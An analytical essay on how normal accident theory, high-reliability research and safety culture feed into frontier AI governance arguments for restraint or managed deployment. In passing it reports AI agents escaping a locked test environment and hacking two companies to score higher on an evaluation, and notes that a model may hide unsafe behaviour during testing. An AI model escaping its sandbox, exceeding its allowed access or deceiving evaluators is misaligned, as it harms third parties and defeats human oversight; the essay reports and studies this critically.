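# How frontier AI governance proposals use normal accident theory, high-reliability research and safety culture

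## The three theories and the documents that borrow from them

Normal accident theory, high-reliability research and the study of safety culture all address why organisations that run dangerous technology have or avoid serious accidents. They developed between 1979 and the late 1990s, mostly from work on nuclear power, naval aviation and the space shuttle. People who write about governing frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models of the day, now borrow from all three. Some use them to argue for restraint, which means not building, pausing, slowing or restricting a technology on the grounds that nobody can make its accidents acceptable. Others use them to argue for managed deployment, which means building and releasing the technology while controlling its risks through organisation, testing and oversight. Researchers still dispute how well the evidence supports each theory,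 even in the industries it came from.

### Three Mile Island and the normal accident

In March 1979, over half of a reactor's core melted at Three Mile Island, a nuclear power plant in Pennsylvania. Charles Perrow, a sociologist of organisations, wrote a paper on the accident for the presidential commission that investigated it. He published his argument in *Normal Accident at Three Mile Island* (1981) and extended it to other industries in his 1984 book *Normal Accidents*.

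The accident began when a faulty valve let water into the equipment that purifies the plant's feedwater, and the pumps supplying the steam generators stopped. Backup pumps started, but staff had left two valves closed after a routine test, so no water got through. Pressure in the reactor rose and a relief valve opened, as it should have, but then it stuck open and cooling water began to escape. The indicator in the control room showed only whether the valve had received a signal to close, so the operators believed it was shut.

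Emergency pumps now began forcing water in, and the gauge readings were confusing. Pressure was low in the core but high and climbing in the pressuriser, the tank that regulates pressure. No instrument measured the water level in the core directly. The operators had been trained to avoid letting the pressuriser fill completely with water, which can damage the system, so they cut back the emergency flow that would have kept the core covered.

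In *Accidents, Normal*, a later encyclopedia entry, Perrow counts four failures at Three Mile Island, three of which had happened before. The operators could easily have handled any one of them alone. The presidential commission still put most of the blame on the operators, and Perrow thought it misunderstood what an error is. In his view, cutting back the water became an error only once people understood the accident, and the operators had to decide before they could understand it. Operators at another plant had done the same thing in 1977, and some of the reactor builder's experts shared their fear of an overfull pressuriser. After Three Mile Island, the builder issued new instructions. Those proved dangerous at a different plant within months, and the next version largely restored the old instructions.

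Perrow traced the trouble to two properties of the plant. One is interactive complexity, which means that the parts of a system can affect one another in ways its designers and operators did not foresee and cannot quickly understand. A chemical plant that uses waste heat from one stage to warm another has this property. An assembly line does not, because a breakdown in the middle has no unexpected effects near the end. Perrow calls such systems linear. The other is tight coupling, which means that a system has so little slack that a failure in one part spreads before anyone can step in. The steam generators at Three Mile Island could boil dry in two or three minutes, compared with fifteen or thirty in other firms' designs. A university is complex but loosely coupled, because someone else can take a sick teacher's class and a bad decision can usually be put off or reversed.

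According to normal accident theory, systems that are both interactively complex and tightly coupled will have serious accidents however well people run them. Perrow calls these accidents "normal" because they arise from the structure of the system, though he says repeatedly that they are rare. He also calls them system accidents, to distinguish them from the far more common accidents caused by an understandable and preventable component failure.

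Perrow placed about two dozen kinds of organisation on a four-cell chart, with one of the two properties on each axis, and used it to conclude who should hold authority in each cell.

| | Linear interactions | Complex interactions |
|---|---|---|
| **Tight coupling** | Dams, rail transport. Central control suits them. | Nuclear plants, chemical plants, aircraft, space missions. They need central control and local discretion at once. |
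| **Loose coupling** | Assembly lines, the post office. Either arrangement works. | Universities, research firms. Local discretion suits them. |

The remedies conflict in the top right cell. A fast process that allows only one sequence of steps calls for central control, because people must respond at once and in a set way, and only those at the top can see the state of the whole system. But when small failures combine in odd ways, only the operators close to them have a chance of working out what is happening, and they need freedom to act on what they find. Perrow doubted that an organisation could be centralised and decentralised at the same time, and saw no clear solution short of a massive redesign, which would considerably reduce efficiency.

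Perrow also did not think that engineers could solve the problem simply by adding more protection. Their usual approach is defence in depth, which uses several layers of safeguards so that one layer catches what another misses. The psychologist James Reason pictured the layers as slices of Swiss cheese, where an accident gets through only if the holes line up. Perrow objected that every added layer is also an added part, which can fail and interact with the other parts in its own ways. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) recounts a clear case. In 1966 a piece of zirconium, installed inside the Fermi demonstration reactor in Michigan as an extra safety feature, broke off and blocked the coolant. The core partly melted, and the reactor did not run again until 1970. At Three Mile Island, the supervisor did not trust a backup cooling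 system because it might leak, and vented radioactive gas instead.

Perrow concluded that systems able to kill hundreds of people at once or contaminate large areas of land should be abandoned, sharply scaled back, or redesigned to be more linear and more loosely coupled. He thought nuclear power should be abandoned, and he still held that view nearly three decades later in *Getting to Catastrophe* (Perrow, 2012).

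Perrow's argument is narrower than secondhand accounts can make it seem. He did not condemn every technology in the top right cell. Aircraft are in that cell too, and he regarded commercial flying as about as safe as anything risky can be. He judged nuclear plants more harshly because of how bad their worst accident could be. He also counted a disaster as a normal accident only if everyone had tried hard to be safe. He therefore excluded Bhopal (the 1984 gas leak at a chemical plant in India), Chernobyl and Fukushima, because management had failed in ordinary, avoidable ways in each of them.

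### The Berkeley studies of organisations that rarely fail

In the mid-1980s Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin and Karlene Roberts, at the University of California, Berkeley, asked why a few organisations hardly ever had a disaster, even though they worked daily with the kind of technology Perrow described. They called these high-reliability organisations. In *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* (1987), they grant that the idea of normal accidents seems well grounded, and they list Bhopal and Chernobyl as meeting Perrow's criteria, though Perrow would not have agreed. Roberts's rule of thumb for identifying a high-reliability organisation was to ask whether it could have failed catastrophically tens of thousands of times but did not.

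The group studied the US air traffic control system, the Navy's nuclear-powered aircraft carriers, and the Californian utility Pacific Gas and Electric, where the researchers looked at the management of the electricity grid and at the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant. In *Advancing Organizational Reliability*, a history of the project, Roberts describes the method as intensive case studies. Formal interviews and questionnaires were of little use early on, because researchers have to know something about a place before they know what to ask. So the group observed the organizations directly. They followed two carriers, the *Carl Vinson* and the *Enterprise*, under four captains, from training off California across the Pacific to the South China Sea.

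A carrier has a steep formal hierarchy, but the researchers found that it became much flatter during flight operations. Events on deck move too fast for an appeal up the chain of command, so even the lowest-ranked sailor there has the authority and the duty to halt flights on seeing something wrong. Superiors may criticise the sailor's judgement afterwards, but they do not punish a mistaken halt. At quieter times, the crew returns to the formal hierarchy. This suggests that one organisation can alternate between centralised and decentralised control as the situation demands, which bears directly on Perrow's dilemma.

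The researchers also took a different view of redundancy, meaning spare capacity and duplicated checks. Much of what they saw on the carriers was people watching other people. Before each landing, crews must set four separate engines to match the speed and weight of the incoming aircraft, so that the cables on deck stop it safely. As many as a dozen people around the ship may be listening for anything unusual as the settings go back and forth. By April 1987 the *Enterprise* had made 250,000 such landings, or about a million settings, and Rochlin and colleagues found no record of an aircraft lost because of a wrong setting. The crew turned over almost completely every forty months. The researchers came to see this as a partial advantage, because nearly everyone on the ship was teaching someone and no routine went unquestioned for long.

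Karl Weick, an organisational psychologist who had joined the Berkeley project early, later worked with Kathleen Sutcliffe to boil research of this kind down to five principles. They published them with David Obstfeld in 1999 and brought them to a wide readership in a 2001 management book, *Managing the Unexpected*. These are the form in which most outsiders, AI researchers included, have met the Berkeley work:

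1. Preoccupation with failure. Staff report and study every error and near miss, and treat a long quiet spell as a reason to look harder.
2. Reluctance to simplify. People with different training examine the same event, so that the first convenient explanation does not settle the matter.
3. Sensitivity to operations. Somebody always has a detailed, current picture of what the system is actually doing.
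4. Commitment to resilience. Teams practise coping with surprises and improvising, on the assumption that prevention will sometimes fail.
5. Deference to expertise. In an emergency, decisions move to whoever knows most about the problem, whatever that person's rank.

The 1999 version called the fifth principle "under-specification of structures", and some AI papers still use that name.

In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan worked out what each of the two theories would predict about the safety of American nuclear weapons during the Cold War, then compared those predictions with the record of accidents and false alarms. He found a long series of near misses, although this looked like a hard case for Perrow's theory because no weapon had ever gone off by accident and the military had every reason to be careful. One night during the Cuban missile crisis in 1962,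 a guard in Minnesota shot at a figure climbing a fence, which turned out to be a bear. The alarm spread to other bases, and at one in Wisconsin faulty wiring set off the signal for nuclear-armed fighters to take off. Sagan concluded that normal accident theory explained the history better, and added two reasons for pessimism. People in such organisations can attend to only so much at once, and the groups inside them protect their own interests, so they train badly and learn the wrong lessons from accidents. According to Perrow, Sagan later argued that redundancy may also do more harm than good. Sagan's comparison established the habit of treating the two theories as rivals, and writers on AI usually encounter them that way.

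### Chernobyl, Challenger and the culture of an organisation

The phrase "safety culture" comes from the international inquiry into the April 1986 reactor explosion at Chernobyl, a Soviet nuclear plant. An advisory group to the International Atomic Energy Agency used it later that year in its first report on the disaster, which blamed the accident mainly on the operators. In 1991 the group defined safety culture as the set of characteristics and attitudes, in organisations and individuals, that gives safety the attention it deserves as an overriding priority. Put more plainly, it is the shared beliefs and habits that determine how much weight safety gets in practice. In 1992 the group revised its account of the accident to give much more weight to the reactor's design, but by then the phrase had spread beyond the report. Researchers usually measure safety culture through safety climate, which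 is what staff say in surveys about safety at their workplace. The term comes with the claim that a good safety culture makes accidents less likely and that leaders can build one.

Diane Vaughan's work on the space shuttle *Challenger* complicates that picture. The shuttle broke apart shortly after launch in January 1986, killing all seven crew, because rubber seals in a booster rocket failed in the cold. Vaughan, a sociologist, spent years on documents and interviews. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) she argued that people had largely followed the rules, contrary to the common account in which managers under schedule pressure overrode their engineers and broke the rules. The design allowed for no damage to the seals, but from the second shuttle flight onwards some came back scorched. Each time, the engineers analysed the damage, found a remaining margin of safety, and recorded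 it through the proper channels as an acceptable risk. The next case then looked tolerable by comparison. Vaughan called this gradual acceptance of a known fault as normal, because nothing had yet gone wrong, the normalisation of deviance. On the eve of the launch some engineers argued against flying in the cold, but they could not produce the kind of proof that their organisation had come to expect.

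Perrow classed the *Challenger* accident as clearly avoidable. If Vaughan is right, it is less obvious how it could have been avoided, because the people involved were already following procedures meant to prevent such accidents.

### Three kinds of AI document, and two kinds of doubt

The AI documents that borrow from this research, or ask for what it recommends, fall into three kinds. Policy papers come from academics, think tanks and advocates. Company frameworks, also called frontier safety frameworks, are developers' published policies on how they test their most capable models for severe risks and how they respond to any they find. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each have one. Official guidance, such as the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, comes from regulators and standards bodies.

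These documents can change the theories they borrow. Dietterich (2018), in *Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations*, an early and widely circulated policy paper, summarises Perrow as holding that catastrophic accidents are unavoidable in any sufficiently complex system with enough feedback loops. This summary omits tight coupling and the point that most system accidents are not catastrophes. *Machine Failing*, a 2024 article on accidents with military software, keeps complexity, tight coupling and the dilemma about authority, but faults both normal accident theory and high-reliability research for looking only at what happens after a system enters service.

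There are two reasons to hesitate over a borrowed claim. One, an evidence limit, is that the theory may not be well supported in the industries it came from. Roberts concedes that most high-reliability research still begins by picking organisations that the researchers already think are, or should be, reliable. Such studies would not show whether accident-prone organisations have the same habits.

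A transfer limit is a reason to doubt that a finding holds for AI, even if it is true in the setting where it was made. La Porte and Paula Consolini wrote in 1991 that people in high-reliability organisations "know almost everything technical about what they are doing", a passage that Dulac and colleagues quote against them. Even if the habits of aircraft carrier crews do prevent accidents, they may do so only because the crews understand their machinery thoroughly. The developers of a large AI model cannot yet explain in any detail how it arrives at most of its answers.

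## The case that AI accidents are inevitable, and what is said to follow

Perrow's theory, applied to AI, leads to an argument for restraint. Nobody can trace how the parts of a large AI system combine to produce a given output, so the system is interactively complex. It is also tightly coupled, because it acts faster than a person can check, often directly on other software. According to the theory, systems with both properties will have serious accidents however well people run them. If the worst of those accidents would be intolerable, running the systems more carefully is not enough, and the remaining options are to stop, slow down or build something different.

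In some ways the argument is stronger for AI than for reactors. Scharre (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, points out that thousands of copies of one program can make the same mistake at once, which thousands of people would almost never do because each person errs differently. Maas (2018), in *Regulating for 'normal AI accidents'*, adds that it is hard to learn from near misses in an opaque system, because it may be unclear what a near miss would look like.

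A clean record would not refute the argument either. Perrow asked in 1984 why there had not been more catastrophic reactor accidents. According to a *Book Review* written for a university course, he answered that large reactors had not run long enough to tell. At the time of Three Mile Island, the industry had 500 reactor-years of experience, but fewer than 35 with reactors of that size. AI developers replace their leading models every few months, so each new model starts with almost no record.

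Yet it is hard to find anyone who argues from Perrow's theory that AI development should be restrained. Writers who use the theory mostly don't go that far, and calls for a halt are mostly based on other arguments.

### Inevitable accidents, safer deployment

Maas, then a legal scholar at the University of Copenhagen, wrote about narrow AI, such as trading algorithms, military systems and software that helps judges set sentences. He worried that regulators might picture an accident with a factory robot or a self-driving car, when he thought the greater danger was an error that spreads through networked systems nobody fully understands.

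Maas's central claim is that emerging AI systems "meet all of the relevant criteria" for normal accidents. As evidence of complexity, he cites past estimates that software contains 15 to 50 errors per thousand lines of code. Machine learning adds to the complexity, because nobody can formally prove how such a system will behave or simulate every situation it will meet. When it fails, the fault could lie in a sensor, the training data or an attacker's input. As evidence of tight coupling, he notes that some systems act too fast for a human supervisor to halt an error in time, and he says their coupling arguably exceeds that of a nuclear reactor. Like Perrow, he expects safeguards to cause some accidents, and he adds that people who trust an automatic safeguard may take more risks.

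He then adds two causes that are not part of Perrow's definition. Developers and operators have goals besides safety, and competition pushes them to cut corners. A team facing a deadline may not report a small anomaly, and a company may hide an incident because the details would reveal how its system works. These additions make the case more realistic but less about inevitability, since for Perrow the purest system accident happens without any production pressure. Pressure makes accidents more frequent by multiplying the small failures that can combine, but regulators can reduce that pressure.

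Maas also allows exceptions. A sentencing algorithm may be badly biased, but courts act on its output slowly enough for someone to notice. In healthcare and transport, everyone involved wants the system to work and has a reason to share lessons. Maas has now narrowed his claim about "all of the relevant criteria" to say that many AI systems are likely to show at least some tendency towards normal accidents. This is much easier to defend but gives a much weaker reason for restraint.

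His recommendations are correspondingly mild. He says regulators should not rely on a human supervisor, who may end up taking the blame. They should look for ways to loosen the coupling of AI systems or make them less opaque, and limit their speed and autonomy outside the settings they were built for. They should also encourage companies to share incident reports, promote variety in the systems in use so that one flaw does not bring down all of them, and fund research into explaining what AI systems do. He does not ask for a halt. He thinks AI is easier to reconfigure than a nuclear plant, which gives him some reason to prefer redesign.

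Maas justifies these measures by appealing to the precautionary principle, under which, roughly, regulators need not wait for proof of a serious harm before acting against it. He gives the principle only one sentence, although he relies on it to move from predicting accidents to claiming a duty to act. The principle could support anything from a reporting rule to a ban, and he does not say why accidents that he treats as "an inevitability" call for the milder end of that range.

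He calls his recommendations "largely speculative" but gives no such warning about normal accident theory, on which they are based. He presents the theory as a useful tool with many applications and does not discuss whether anyone has tested its predictions.

### Autonomous weapons and national security

Scharre wrote his report for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank that works on defence. It compares weapons that would select and attack targets on their own with weapons that need a person's approval for each attack. He compares them by what he calls damage potential, the harm a system could do from when it starts to fail until a person can correct it. Requiring approval keeps that interval short. An autonomous weapon could keep attacking the wrong targets until it ran out of ammunition.

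His main military case is the American Patriot air-defence system, which shot down two friendly aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. On 24 March a battery misidentified a British Tornado as a missile. The equipment for identifying friendly aircraft performed badly, as it had in many exercises, and the operator trusted the machine and approved the shot. On 2 April another battery registered a missile that did not exist, probably because of electromagnetic interference. The operator brought the battery to "ready" but had forgotten, or never knew, that it was set to fire automatically. It fired and hit an American F/A-18. Army investigators could not explain why the missile homed in on that plane.

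These were two of only eleven Patriot engagements in the campaign. But with sixty batteries in the field and 41,000 sorties by allied aircraft, there were millions of chances to mistake a friendly plane for a threat. Scharre concludes that even a weapon that tests as 99.99 per cent safe, with one error in 10,000 encounters, could attack friendly forces hundreds of times over millions of encounters.

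This is a good point, though it is not quite Perrow's. If each use of a system carries the same independent chance *p* of an accident, the chance of at least one accident in *n* uses is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*, which approaches certainty as *n* grows. This holds for lifts and kitchen knives as well as for Patriot batteries, regardless of complexity or coupling. Perrow's theory is about why nobody can reduce *p* to zero in certain systems, however hard they try. Scharre conflates the two ideas when he writes that normal accidents may be unlikely but are inevitable "over a long enough time horizon". He also uses *Challenger* and Fukushima as examples, neither of which Perrow counted as a normal accident.

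Scharre considers the reply from high-reliability research. Between 1915 and 1963, the US Navy lost sixteen submarines outside combat. It then introduced a strict safety programme called SUBSAFE, and by 2003 it had lost only one more, which the programme had not certified. Scharre accepts this record, but thinks it "effectively impossible" to hold every autonomous weapon, across many services and countries, to the same standard.

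He regards the accidents as inevitable and doubts that good organisation can be spread widely enough to control them. He quotes Perrow's line that people must live with such systems, shut them down or radically redesign them, but he does not ask for a ban. He recommends that armed forces keep a human involved wherever they can, accept the risk of full autonomy only where the military need is very high, and work towards international "rules of the road". The Stop Killer Robots campaign, which wants much firmer limits, lists the report among its resources.

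Eight years later, the same think tank, CNAS, looked at AI catastrophes more broadly in *Catalyzing Crisis* (2024), which sorts the sources of risk into four groups. The group about putting AI into complex systems includes "tight coupling" and "eroded sensitivity to operations", which echoes one of the five high-reliability principles. The group about the conditions in which people develop AI includes "deficient safety cultures". One table therefore contains terms from all three bodies of research, but CNAS does not share Perrow's pessimism. It calls the risks "manageable", recommends better testing and national resilience, and warns against dwelling on worst cases at the expense of a technology it considers strategically indispensable.

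CNAS also judges that AI catastrophes are especially likely to start in China, because of the government's haste, its record of mishandling crises and its censorship of information about accidents. That may be right, but it attributes accidents to management, whereas on a strict reading of Perrow, a complex and tightly coupled system will have accidents in any country, however it is managed.

### What advocates of a halt argue from

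In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning non-profit, published an open letter called *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. It asked AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. It argued that nobody, including the developers, can understand, predict or reliably control such systems. The letter's precedents are technologies that societies have deliberately held back, such as human cloning, and it does not mention Perrow or any industrial accident. The campaign groups PauseAI and ControlAI, which want international limits on the most powerful AI, likewise argue mainly that AI could surpass people and escape their control.

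Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, come closer to accident research in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They use Chernobyl as an example of a problem in which processes run fast, feed on themselves and leave little margin for error, which sounds much like tight coupling. They argue that training gives an AI goals its makers did not choose, that a superhuman AI would pursue those goals at humanity's expense, and that there would be no second attempt. This argument does not depend on small failures combining, so whether Perrow was right about nuclear plants has little bearing on it.

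The employee letter of July 2026, *Pacing the Frontier*, is milder. The signatories ask the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development, but they do not ask anyone to slow down yet. They argue that AI may soon automate AI research, that progress could then outrun people's ability to understand or control the results, and that competition keeps any one company or country from slowing alone. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* (2026) reprints the letter in full, with 1,224 signatures from staff at the leading companies.

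The letter does not use accident theory or mention any accidents, though it could have cited a recent one. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that OpenAI had disclosed only a week earlier that its own AI agents had escaped a locked test environment, reached the internet and hacked into at least two other companies while trying to score higher on a cybersecurity evaluation.

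Some signatories added comments, which *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026) copied from the letter's website. Leo Gao of OpenAI likens self-improving AI to a runaway chain reaction. Alex Zhao, also of OpenAI, recalls the fear among Manhattan Project scientists that a test might ignite the atmosphere. Both nuclear comparisons describe a single process running out of control, whereas Perrow's accidents come from several small failures that combine.

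Soares thought the letter was too soft. In remarks that Mowshowitz quotes, he compares AI to a bridge. He says experts disagree about whether AI's chance of destroying civilisation is 2–20% or above 90%, and that if they disagreed like that about a bridge, "it'd be closed immediately". Bridges are not on Perrow's chart, but they would presumably sit near dams, among the linear systems. The comparison depends entirely on the size of the estimated risk, so it would apply equally well to a simple, slow technology.

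### Perrow's own policy test

Perrow, too, considered more than whether accidents were inevitable when judging whether to abandon a technology. In *Normal Accidents* he weighed each technology's catastrophic potential against the cost of its alternatives. The *Book Review* explains that by catastrophic potential he meant the potential for a single accident to kill hundreds of people outright or do lasting harm to many thousands more. He counted bystanders and future generations among the possible victims, as well as operators and passengers.

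He drew three policies from this. He would abandon nuclear weapons and nuclear power, because their worst accidents were so terrible and he thought society could do without both technologies. He would restrict marine transport and genetic engineering. He would tolerate and improve the rest, including chemical plants, airliners, dams and mines. Chemical plants share a cell with nuclear plants on his chart, so his different treatment of them depends partly on what society would lose by giving each one up.

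The test covers only accidents. Perrow set aside the main harms of burning fossil fuels, for example, because they are diffuse and arise when the plant works as designed. For the same reason, the test would leave out deliberate misuse of AI and much of the harm from AI that does what its owner wants.

Of the writers on AI discussed above, only Scharre attempts anything like this weighing, and he does it case by case. A defence against very fast missiles may have no time to wait for human approval, and humans may be unable to give it if an enemy has jammed communications. Waiting does almost no harm when the attackers are on foot, so he considers the military value of fully autonomous weapons against people "questionable, at best". This is close to Perrow's method, except that he weighs military need instead of the cost of alternatives.

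Maas mentions that removing the risk might mean giving up many of AI's benefits, but he does not weigh the risk against those benefits. CNAS calls the technology indispensable, which amounts to treating the drawbacks of the alternatives as prohibitive without estimating them. The two open letters focus on the danger and do not assess the drawbacks of the alternatives.

Anyone who did apply the test would first have to decide what the alternative to a frontier model is. For many jobs it might be a smaller model, or the same model with a person approving each step, and switching to it would sacrifice little. For automating AI research, the alternative is human researchers working more slowly. The signatories of *Pacing the Frontier* want to make it possible to gain time, so some of them would count that slowness as a benefit. I therefore expect the test to give different results for different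 uses of the same model.

### From inevitable accidents to stopping

The claim that some accidents are inevitable does not imply that a catastrophe is likely, and neither claim implies that anyone should stop developing AI. Those conclusions require several further premises, and Perrow's theory supplies few of them.

First, the accidents must be capable of becoming catastrophes, and must do so often enough to matter. Perrow thought this was rare. Bhopal killed between 4,000 and 10,000 people, but hundreds of chemical plants with the same potential had run for decades without another disaster on that scale. The US government later counted 17 releases in the United States over twenty years that could have been as bad. Each time, some other condition for catastrophe was missing, such as the wrong wind, a crowd nearby or a lack of warning. Perrow concluded that it is "very hard to have a catastrophe".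 AI may lack these limits, since software doesn't need wind to spread, but that claim needs its own argument.

The catastrophe must also be likely within a period that people care about. A disaster with a 1% chance each year has about a 63% chance of happening at least once in a century, while one with a yearly chance of 1 in 10,000 has about a 1% chance. Both are "inevitable" over a long enough time. Normal accident theory cannot be used to tell which kind AI is, and Scharre warns that nobody can predict such rates accurately. He cites the physicist Richard Feynman, who found that people at NASA put the chance of losing a space shuttle anywhere from 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000, with the engineers giving the higher risk. Even a low rate would be alarming if humanity could not recover from the first catastrophe, which is why Yudkowsky and Soares's argument depends heavily on the claim that there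 is no second attempt.

Next, the case for stopping requires that redesign fail or cost too much. If engineers can make a system simpler or give it more slack, the accidents were inevitable only for the old design. Perrow reports that almost all the systems that started out complex and tightly coupled became less so. Air traffic control, for instance, became less tightly coupled once controllers could keep aircraft in separate, narrow lanes. He even allowed that people might in time find ways to make nuclear plants highly reliable. Maas's recommendations rest on a similar hope. An advocate of stopping would have to show why that hope is misplaced for frontier models, or why developers need to stop while they look for a better design.

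Perrow's test also requires that what people give up by stopping be worth less than the harm they avoid. Writers on AI have mostly not applied this half of the test.

Finally, restraint has to reduce accidents overall. If one careful company stops and its rivals carry on, the accidents may happen elsewhere, possibly at less careful companies. Scharre makes a related point about war, where no outside authority can pause the fighting as a stock exchange can halt trading when prices crash. *Pacing the Frontier* says that the world still lacks the tools to slow every developer at once, and asks the US government to help build them.

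## The case that well-run organisations can manage hazardous AI

Research on high-reliability organisations offers a direct reply to the case for restraint. Researchers have observed organisations that have run dangerous technology for decades with hardly a disaster, and have described their habits. If AI developers and the organisations that use their models adopt the same habits, they should be able to keep the risk low without giving up the technology.

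This argument does not require Perrow to be wrong about complexity and tight coupling. The Berkeley group thought it had found several organisations that had both properties and had avoided disaster for reasons other than luck. If even a few such organisations exist, the two properties alone do not determine whether a disaster will happen.

The research also suits AI because it does not assume reliable components, and AI models are known to be unreliable. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), a paper on what AI developers could learn from past disasters, draws on Roberts's work to argue that organisations can sometimes stay safe with components they know to be unreliable, as long as people actively manage the weaknesses.

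Organisations can also resolve Perrow's dilemma about authority. Aircraft carrier crews switch between central and local control as the situation demands. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (Williams and Yampolskiy, 2021) describes a way to have both at once, in which leaders set the goals and safety culture for everyone and operators make their own decisions on the spot. This probably works when the shared training is sound. It would not have been enough at Three Mile Island, because the operators who cut back the cooling water were following their training.

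The argument rests on four claims: some organisations' good safety records are not luck, their habits explain those records, the same habits would work for AI, and AI organisations will adopt them. Researchers still dispute the first two claims, but writers on AI have mostly taken them for granted and concentrated on how to apply the habits.

### Who has to be reliable

The Berkeley group studied crews and control rooms. Writers on AI have applied its findings to software, groups of institutions, a whole industry and a field of research, with less evidence to support each successive application.

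Dietterich, a computer scientist at Oregon State University, stays closest to the original high-reliability research. He argues that in any high-risk use of AI, the people and the software together must work as a high-reliability organisation. One of his examples is the American cruiser *Vincennes*, which had a highly automated defence system called Aegis and shot down an Iranian airliner, killing everyone on board. The Navy later adopted high-reliability practices on its Aegis cruisers.

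Dietterich turns the five principles into requirements for the software:

- It should watch its own behaviour, its human team and its surroundings for anomalies and near misses.
- It should combine several different models, so that an error in one does not decide the outcome.
- Its operators should be able to understand its structure and predict what it will do.
- It should replan as events unfold, together with its operators, and not simply carry out a fixed plan.
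- It should keep track of what it and each operator are good at, so that it can send a problem to whoever can best handle it.

Dietterich would also have the software monitor the human team for overconfidence, complacency and inattention, and let it halt operations when it finds them, as the lowest-ranked sailor on an aircraft carrier's deck can. Perrow would see this monitor as one more part that can fail and interact with the rest. A mistaken halt could also be dangerous in a process that has to keep running, a risk Dietterich does not discuss.

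Dietterich's other lesson is that nobody should deploy AI where the organisation around it cannot be highly reliable. He cites fifteen trials of face recognition at public events by the police in South Wales. The system correctly identified 234 people with outstanding arrest warrants but raised 2,451 false alarms, so about 91% of its alarms were wrong. He thinks a police force could cope with this through careful procedures, such as having a person check every alarm. But an officer with face recognition in a body camera, facing someone who may be armed, has no time to check. He finds it hard to imagine any organisational design that would make that use safe.

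Taken literally, this rule is demanding. Roberts counted an organisation as high-reliability if it could have failed tens of thousands of times and did not, and an organisation that has just started using AI has no such record. Dietterich had in mind specialised systems used by police forces and navies, but a general-purpose model goes to millions of people and businesses, few of which operate like an aircraft carrier's crew. His rule would therefore forbid many high-risk uses that the model's developer permits, or at least leave the developer to find out who its users are.

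Critch and Krueger (2020) apply the idea to groups of institutions in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, a long survey of research that might help prevent human extinction. They ask how several institutions could jointly oversee one powerful AI system. They draw on Perrow for lessons about failure and on high-reliability research for lessons about success. By then, high-reliability research had also covered several nuclear plants and a large Californian fire department.

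They argue for joint oversight because a committee pools its members' knowledge and is less likely to take a risk that only one member would accept. They also list ways it could go wrong, two of which closely resemble Perrow's two properties. Institutions that depend on one another may fail together, as in tight coupling, and their operations may become entangled and produce unexpected errors, as in interactive complexity. Joint oversight could therefore create some of the conditions for a normal accident among the overseers.

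Critch and Krueger say only that "perhaps" someone could one day turn the Berkeley group's high-reliability research into quantitative principles for delegating tasks to AI. Their caution seems right, because the group studied how single organisations keep failures rare, while Critch and Krueger want several institutions to prevent an event that must never happen.

*Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance* (Simpson, Ortega and Trager, 2025) argues that cooperation between companies has been key to improving safety in aviation and nuclear power, and that it could also reduce the risks of frontier AI without burdening firms excessively. The paper draws four lessons from each industry, using regulators' documents, expert assessments, incident statistics and case histories. From these it derives five recommendations for industry consortia, such as the Frontier Model Forum, and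 two for national regulators. However, airlines and nuclear operators cooperate under regulators who can ground aircraft and shut down reactors, so it is hard to tell how much of their safety record comes from voluntary cooperation.

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) want independent experts with access to confidential information to check AI companies' safety claims. They cite a less comfortable example from aviation, the Boeing 737 MAX. Two of the aircraft crashed, in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. The American regulator had delegated so much of its work that Boeing certified 96% of the aircraft's parts itself. In internal surveys, 39% of the Boeing employees who were supposed to represent the regulator reported "undue pressure" from management, and 29% feared consequences if they raised safety concerns.

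Commercial aviation still has an exceptional safety record, as Brundage and colleagues also say, but that record seems to depend on outsiders who can check a company's work as well as on good habits inside the company. A frontier AI company that adopted only the habits would be copying just part of what made aviation safe.

Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, applies the principles of high-reliability organisations to AI safety research itself. Navaie proposes a code under which, for example, an outside team would try to refute every major safety claim, reflecting these organisations' preoccupation with failure. Researchers would also keep a register of what they do not know, reflecting the organisations' reluctance to simplify. Navaie adds that the ethos of high-reliability research supports the view that "extreme rigor and mindfulness can prevent disasters".

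Navaie tests the need for the code more carefully than the claim that mindfulness can prevent disasters. In a pilot study of ten papers on AI alignment, none cited an independent check of its central result. Because the sample is so small, the true share of papers with such a check could still be as high as 28%. Navaie also says that the code is a proposal and not "a validated intervention", because nobody has shown that papers that follow it are more reliable. The claim about mindfulness has no similar caveat.

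Navaie identifies a serious limit to applying high-reliability practices to AI. An advanced model may hide unsafe behaviour during testing, so a passed test may itself be a sign of deception. Faulty landing gear on a carrier does not behave differently during inspections. High-reliability practices depend on noticing small signs of trouble early, so they would be much less useful if the system concealed those signs.

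Competition is also an obstacle, because a company that submits to hostile checking alone bears the costs while its rivals move ahead. Navaie suggests that journals, funders and regulators should require the checks, so that everyone bears the same costs. Competitive pressure weakens the idea that AI companies can simply choose to become highly reliable.

### Managing AI without highly reliable developers

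Some people who favour managed deployment rely on resilience instead. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor recommend it as "the overarching approach to catastrophic risks". They argue that people should think about AI as they do about other technologies, not as something humanlike. Drastic measures based on the fear that nobody could control a superintelligent AI would, they argue, make things much worse.

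"Commitment to resilience" is also one of the five high-reliability principles, but there it refers to teams that practise coping with surprises. Narayanan and Kapoor mean that society as a whole should be able to withstand harm, whichever organisation causes it. Their argument about misuse depends on the balance between attackers and defenders, as they explain in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, a later essay in the series. Better habits inside an AI company would affect that balance only slightly.

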